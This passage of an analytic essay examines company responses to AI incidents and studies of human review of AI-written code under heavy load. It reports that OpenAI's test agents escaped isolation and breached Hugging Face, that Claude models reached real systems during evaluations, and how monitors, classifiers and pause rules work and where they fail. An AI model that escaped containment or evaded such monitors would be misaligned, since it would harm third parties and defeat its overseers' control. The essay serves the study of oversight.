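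Company responses are a more direct test, because companies can change their rules within weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that staff had missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June.

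People had seen some of the evidence and failed to act on it, but OpenAI responded mainly with technical controls rather than more meetings and sign-offs. In its first announcement in July, OpenAI promised "strict controls in infrastructure". Its later plan requires researchers to run high-risk code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the test environments to look for weaknesses. Software must also monitor the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever models above a certain capability use tools in training or evaluation.

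The main new human check depends on that software. When the monitor raises a severe alert, it pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to its technical report, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before anyone stops a run. During the attack, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July, and by 04:38 a server there had disclosed its internal configuration.

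OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at finding this sort of behaviour, so the monitor would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

When overworked people skip a check, they can usually carry on working, as a warehouse driver can if she doesn't check her straps. Under the 30-minute rule, however, an OpenAI engineer who cannot clear an alert is supposed to stop the experiment. An overloaded team that follows the rule will therefore halt too much work, and its colleagues will complain. The danger is that someone responds by making the monitor less sensitive.

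OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It intends to rely less on people in emergencies. It is developing a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and it says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

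### What Anthropic announced on 31 August

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations, because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, so an accident at one company led to new rules at another.

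Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its hacking evaluations and riskier training, and has since lifted most of those pauses. When a model tries to escape a test, a new classifier, a program that sorts activity into permitted and suspicious, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents.

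Anthropic added some human review. A few high-risk training environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, will stay paused until someone reviews them manually. Before the real test begins, outside partners should watch closely while a model tries to break out of the test environment. Anthropic is also making it harder for its reviewers to dismiss automated warnings about training environments, because some had wrongly dismissed them as false alarms.

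The cause of that last change predates the July disclosures. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and each flagged environment needed a human decision. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass again before use. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments during the freeze. Anthropic tightened review because of the volume of work as well as the defects.

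The instructions to partners show how a rulebook can grow without more review of an AI system's output. Partners are now asked to verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and state in every prompt what the model may touch. Each instruction addresses something that went wrong at Anthropic or OpenAI. An evaluator who runs hundreds of tests will probably have to automate the settings check. Otherwise, they will be strongly tempted to verify the first few and assume the rest are correct.

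In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where the right response is presumably to give up.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off

The press reports about Amazon in March 2026 describe a case much closer to classic procedural inflation. Four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in a single week, and one locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on the *Financial Times*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice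 president. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements were false. It said only one incident had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none had involved AI-written code. The company had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

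Both accounts might be true if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or never made compulsory. Amazon has a commercial reason to play down problems with AI tools, but the newspapers saw plans, not evidence that engineers sought approval. If Amazon's explanation is right, a sign-off might not have helped much, since the senior engineer could have trusted the same wiki. Correcting the wiki page would have removed the cause without taking anyone's time afterwards.

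### Counting the company measures

The table sorts the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced. For OpenAI, it covers the numbered security and monitoring changes in the technical report and the two training pauses. For Anthropic, it covers the changes in the August post that followed the July disclosures and the stricter rule on dismissing warnings. Monitoring includes using AI models to test whether an environment holds. The table omits Amazon because Amazon denies the one measure that would count.

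| Company | Added human review | Automated monitoring | Technical containment | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 14 | 10 | 5 |

Human review accounts for four of the 33 measures in the table, or 12 per cent. The table leaves out OpenAI's 13 changes to training and alignment tests, its four changes to incident responsibilities, and two of Anthropic's instructions on preparing tests. Counting the four responsibility changes as human review would raise its share to eight of 37, or 22 per cent. Either way, the prediction that companies would respond mostly with human review was wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic.

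The totals depend on how a company divides up its announcements, and a short item can take more effort than a long list. More importantly, automated monitoring creates work for people. Anthropic's classifier alerts a person, and OpenAI's alerts the security team. If a company announced only a new monitor, but it raised 400 alerts a week and each took 15 minutes to judge, staff would need 100 hours a week to review them. The count therefore understates how much human checking the companies added, perhaps by a great deal.

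OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual because their agents acted faster than a person could approve each step, and because the companies have the skill to build monitors and an interest in showing that AI can supervise AI. Hospitals usually respond to incidents with training or paperwork, but they might well add a human sign-off, because they can require one the same day.

The EU keeps adding human-review requirements, but most were not prompted by an incident. The two AI companies were responding to incidents, mostly with measures other than human review. Only California's law and the disputed Amazon rule seem to link an incident closely to a human check, and California's check already existed.

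### Checks handed to software

Companies have also taken people out of some checks. Coding agents can ask their user for permission before a risky step. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. Anthropic uses classifiers in a similar way for some of its most autonomous internal agents, and has software review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Newspapers reported the opposite change at Amazon, which also concerned the approval of coding agents' work.

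These human checks may have been easier to remove than old safety rules, because a manager who replaces a permission prompt with a classifier can say the check still happens.

The evidence that the replacement works is preliminary. OpenAI ran auto-review on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions it would also have flagged, and a test on old records cannot show how well it handles agents that adapt to being blocked. Users once saw every request but now see only those the reviewing model passes on, so they cannot notice what it misses unless someone regularly checks a sample of the actions it allowed.

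## Measurements of human review of AI under load

Software companies provide the best measurements of how people review AI's work, because their tools log every proposed change and approval. Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it takes effect.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests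 as AI-written.

The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages make reviewers look less careful than the absolute numbers do. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but the total grew so much that the number they commented on rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Each person's capacity for close review seems to have been nearly fixed, and most of the extra output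 was approved without comment or got no human review. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Close review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish, and in 2026 they took more than 73. The company's overall times recovered only because fewer changes went through close review.

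Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat. Developers submitted more bug fixes in the week or two after an AI-written change, but they also submitted more new features, so they seem to have been busier overall. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the lost human reviews may not have been preventing such defects. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

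Part of the decline in human review was official policy, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This differs from the army's false training reports because managers openly relaxed the check. But the company judged its success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not reflect the loss of human review.

Public projects show a similar lack of review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that happens. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

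People who do review AI-generated code may examine it more closely. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. These results are compatible with the fall in coverage, because a reviewer who spends longer on each AI-written change has time for fewer of them.

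### Reading a high approval rate

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub over about seven months. They approved 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less closely after a run of good experiences.

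The drop in comments does not by itself show that reviewers read less closely. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so comments would fall as approvals rose in any case. The coding agents also received updates during 2025, but Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the code had improved. They acknowledge that approving more of it would be rational if it had.

Approval rates are even higher for coding agents' permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of them. That figure doesn't prove carelessness either. If 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97 per cent. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only about one of the dangerous ones.

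For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They caught the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

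This is the most direct evidence that people check less well as they handle more approvals. It goes further than the study of doctors' reminders, which counted responses but not mistakes. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also worked in a test environment, where destroying a file would have mattered little to them, and the result supports a product that replaces the prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session.

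Other experiments find that people miss errors even without a heavy load. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. People may check more carefully when their own customer database is at stake.

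### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's 2026 data suggest that people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this figure exceeds 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

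Watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong may well be better supervision than approving each command. But an interruption rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more mistakes, or because they give the agent harder work and it makes more mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start.

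Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The product offers these options, so these users aren't breaking a rule, but an employer who assumes that a person approves each risky step would often be wrong.

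### One reviewer's time budget

He and colleagues did not time the reviews, so a time budget for their reviewers must combine measurements with assumptions. The budget here assumes that each developer at the company reviews as many pull requests as they write and reads each one line by line.

| Input | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests to review per working day | 1.4 | 2.5 | Measured for writing; assumed equal for reviewing |
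| Average lines changed in each | 247 | 288 | Calculated from measured monthly averages |
| Lines a person can properly check in an hour | 300 | 300 | Assumed |
| Minutes for a real check of each | 49 | 58 | Calculated |
| Minutes needed per day | 69 | 145 | Calculated |
| Minutes available for review per day | 120 | 120 | Assumed |
| Largest share that can get a real check | 100% | 83% | Calculated |

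On these assumptions, the reviewer goes from having 51 minutes to spare each day to being 25 minutes short. This result depends heavily on the inputs. With two and a half hours a day, the reviewer could still check everything in 2026, but with one hour they could check only 41 per cent. If the reviewer can properly check 200 lines an hour instead of 300, two hours cover 56 per cent.

The measured figures are both below 83 per cent, with 68 per cent of pull requests receiving any human review and 21 per cent receiving comments from reviewers. The reviewers may have had less than two hours, needed longer for each change, or decided that many changes did not deserve a close look. Measuring the minutes reviewers spend would help distinguish between these explanations.

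Anthropic writes that permission prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A developer who gets 200 and needs 30 seconds to judge each one properly would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on them, spread over 200 interruptions.

### Green's objection

An older objection to human review is that it can fail even when reviewers have enough time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. They follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. For example, American judges often overrode algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and often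 treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also argued that requiring human review can do harm by making a bad algorithm seem safe and shifting blame to its operators. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works, and then win public approval.

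Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer cannot verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A programmer can run the code, which should make errors easier to find. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But Anthropic's testers did badly even though the command was clearly dangerous, so his objection applies to more than predictions about people.

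*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies to such criticism by defining effective oversight as oversight that reduces risk, then examining how the system's design, the person overseeing it and that person's working conditions help or hinder it. This is more useful to an employer than a general verdict on human oversight, because an employer can change working conditions. Someone still has to show that a particular arrangement reduces risk, which is close to what Green demanded.

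*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because reading an agent's output does not reliably reveal its errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. Even if this is right, people may not be able to provide that supervision, and watching an agent at work can take more time than reading the result.

### Does human review repeat the pattern?

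The strongest similarity is that review work grows with machine output, while the number of reviewers grows much more slowly. Each new safety rule adds a term to the time-budget sum. A rule that a person must approve every change is a single term, but it takes more hours each year as the number of changes rises. Human review can therefore become impossible to do properly even if no rules are added, and counting rules would not reveal the problem.

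More accurate AI does not necessarily solve the problem of overloaded human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI and halves its error rate through better screening. It still makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before. Human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so very accurate output can be harder to check.

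A company could limit the AI output it accepts to what its reviewers can check, much as the authorities grounded aircraft in the ash cloud. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output, but their account mentions none for review. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with Claude's code. A company whose reviewers cannot keep up has a strong commercial reason to let changes bypass review.

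The analogy is weaker when it comes to removing rules. Safety rules tend to stay in place, but Anthropic replaced a human check within months. Since 14 August 2026, a classifier, rather than a person, has judged risky steps by default in new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic could do this because the check was its own and it could measure how often the check failed, whereas a bank cannot drop a review that the law gives its customers.

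Software can refuse to run a command or accept a change until somebody approves it, so a programmer can't skip the approval the way the warehouse driver can skip a strap check. But the software can't make people read what they approve. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, and the record doesn't show which of those reviewers read the code. If people approve without reading, enforcement produces a complete set of approvals without any checking, which is how the US Army ended up with its training certificates.

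Software development leaves a record of skipped reviews. A study by He and colleagues counted unreviewed changes across 196,212 pull requests, whereas nobody could have reconstructed the road workers' exposure to vibration from their timesheets. Managers who look can therefore see falling coverage early. These records are much less useful for judging quality, because a silent approval after 30 minutes of reading looks the same as one after five seconds unless the company also logs the time. Planting errors can help show whether reviewers catch problems, and this is easier to do in software than on a motorway.

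Handing checks to AI is the most important difference because it directly relieves the shortage of time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for its testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval. This second result is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic does not report how many harmless actions the classifier blocked in either case.

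AI checkers also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all passages he had deleted, so the systems were worse at noticing missing text than incorrect text. He did not measure false alarms, which a person would have to spend time checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 per cent of their points, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer may therefore add less than a second person would.

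*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that handing checks to AI only postpones the problem, because someone accountable has to verify the AI checker, however many checkers are in the chain. A person does have to be responsible in the end, but that person need not examine every output. An auditor who tests 200 of a classifier's decisions a month does the same amount of work whether the classifier makes ten thousand or ten million.

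Amalberti's ranking supports adding rules for AI, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the technology is far from ultra-safe. But the ranking concerns whether a rule makes work safer if people follow it, and people may be unable to follow even a valuable rule, as happens with primary-care doctors and their guidelines. Restricting what AI agents can reach is the equivalent of his limits on when dangerous work may go ahead, and it takes none of a reviewer's time once in place.

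### Ways to limit the load

The most common proposal is to review changes according to their risk. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to monitor what people no longer look at. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier judge every step of his own coding work but switches back to manual approval for work that touches other teams, such as reviewing their pull requests.

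Choosing which changes to review by risk could stop many more harmful ones. Suppose a team gets 100 changes a week, has time to check 20 properly, and catches 70 per cent of the harmful changes among those it checks. If it picks the 20 at random, it stops 14 per cent of all harmful changes. If it picks 20 that contain 80 per cent of the harmful changes, it stops 56 per cent. The benefit depends on accurate sorting, and developers in a hurry have a reason to label their own changes low-risk. Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares review by risk with review of everything.

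Restricting what an agent can reach means users have to approve fewer steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The work moves from the daily user to whoever maintains the restrictions, which is worthwhile if one configuration replaces thousands of approval prompts.

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding instead of requiring a signature on everything. Independent auditors would choose a piece of an AI company's research or engineering and question those responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. If the team could not explain its own work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The auditors would choose some of the work at random. If a share *p* of all work would fail,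 the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. If one piece of work in 1,000 would fail, even a 90 per cent chance takes about 2,300. Sampling is therefore good at revealing that a whole organisation has stopped understanding its work, but poor at finding rare dangers. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of trouble to choose some audits when failures are uncommon. They have not tried the scheme, and auditors whose findings could stop a release would face pressure to be lenient.

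Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and showing reviewers how their approval rates change alongside later defects. These ideas are also untested. Rotation would work only if habituation is the problem, and it would slow review, because someone new to a piece of code takes longer to check it. If long runs are checked, reviewers could learn to reject a harmless change now and then to break the run.

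Planted errors would be harder to game, and companies could use them to test any of these schemes. A company could plant one dangerous command in every few thousand prompts, at random moments, and compare the share its staff catch when they see 20 prompts a day with the share they catch when they see 200. Anthropic's study already has most of this design, but it lacks random assignment of the load in the developers' own projects.
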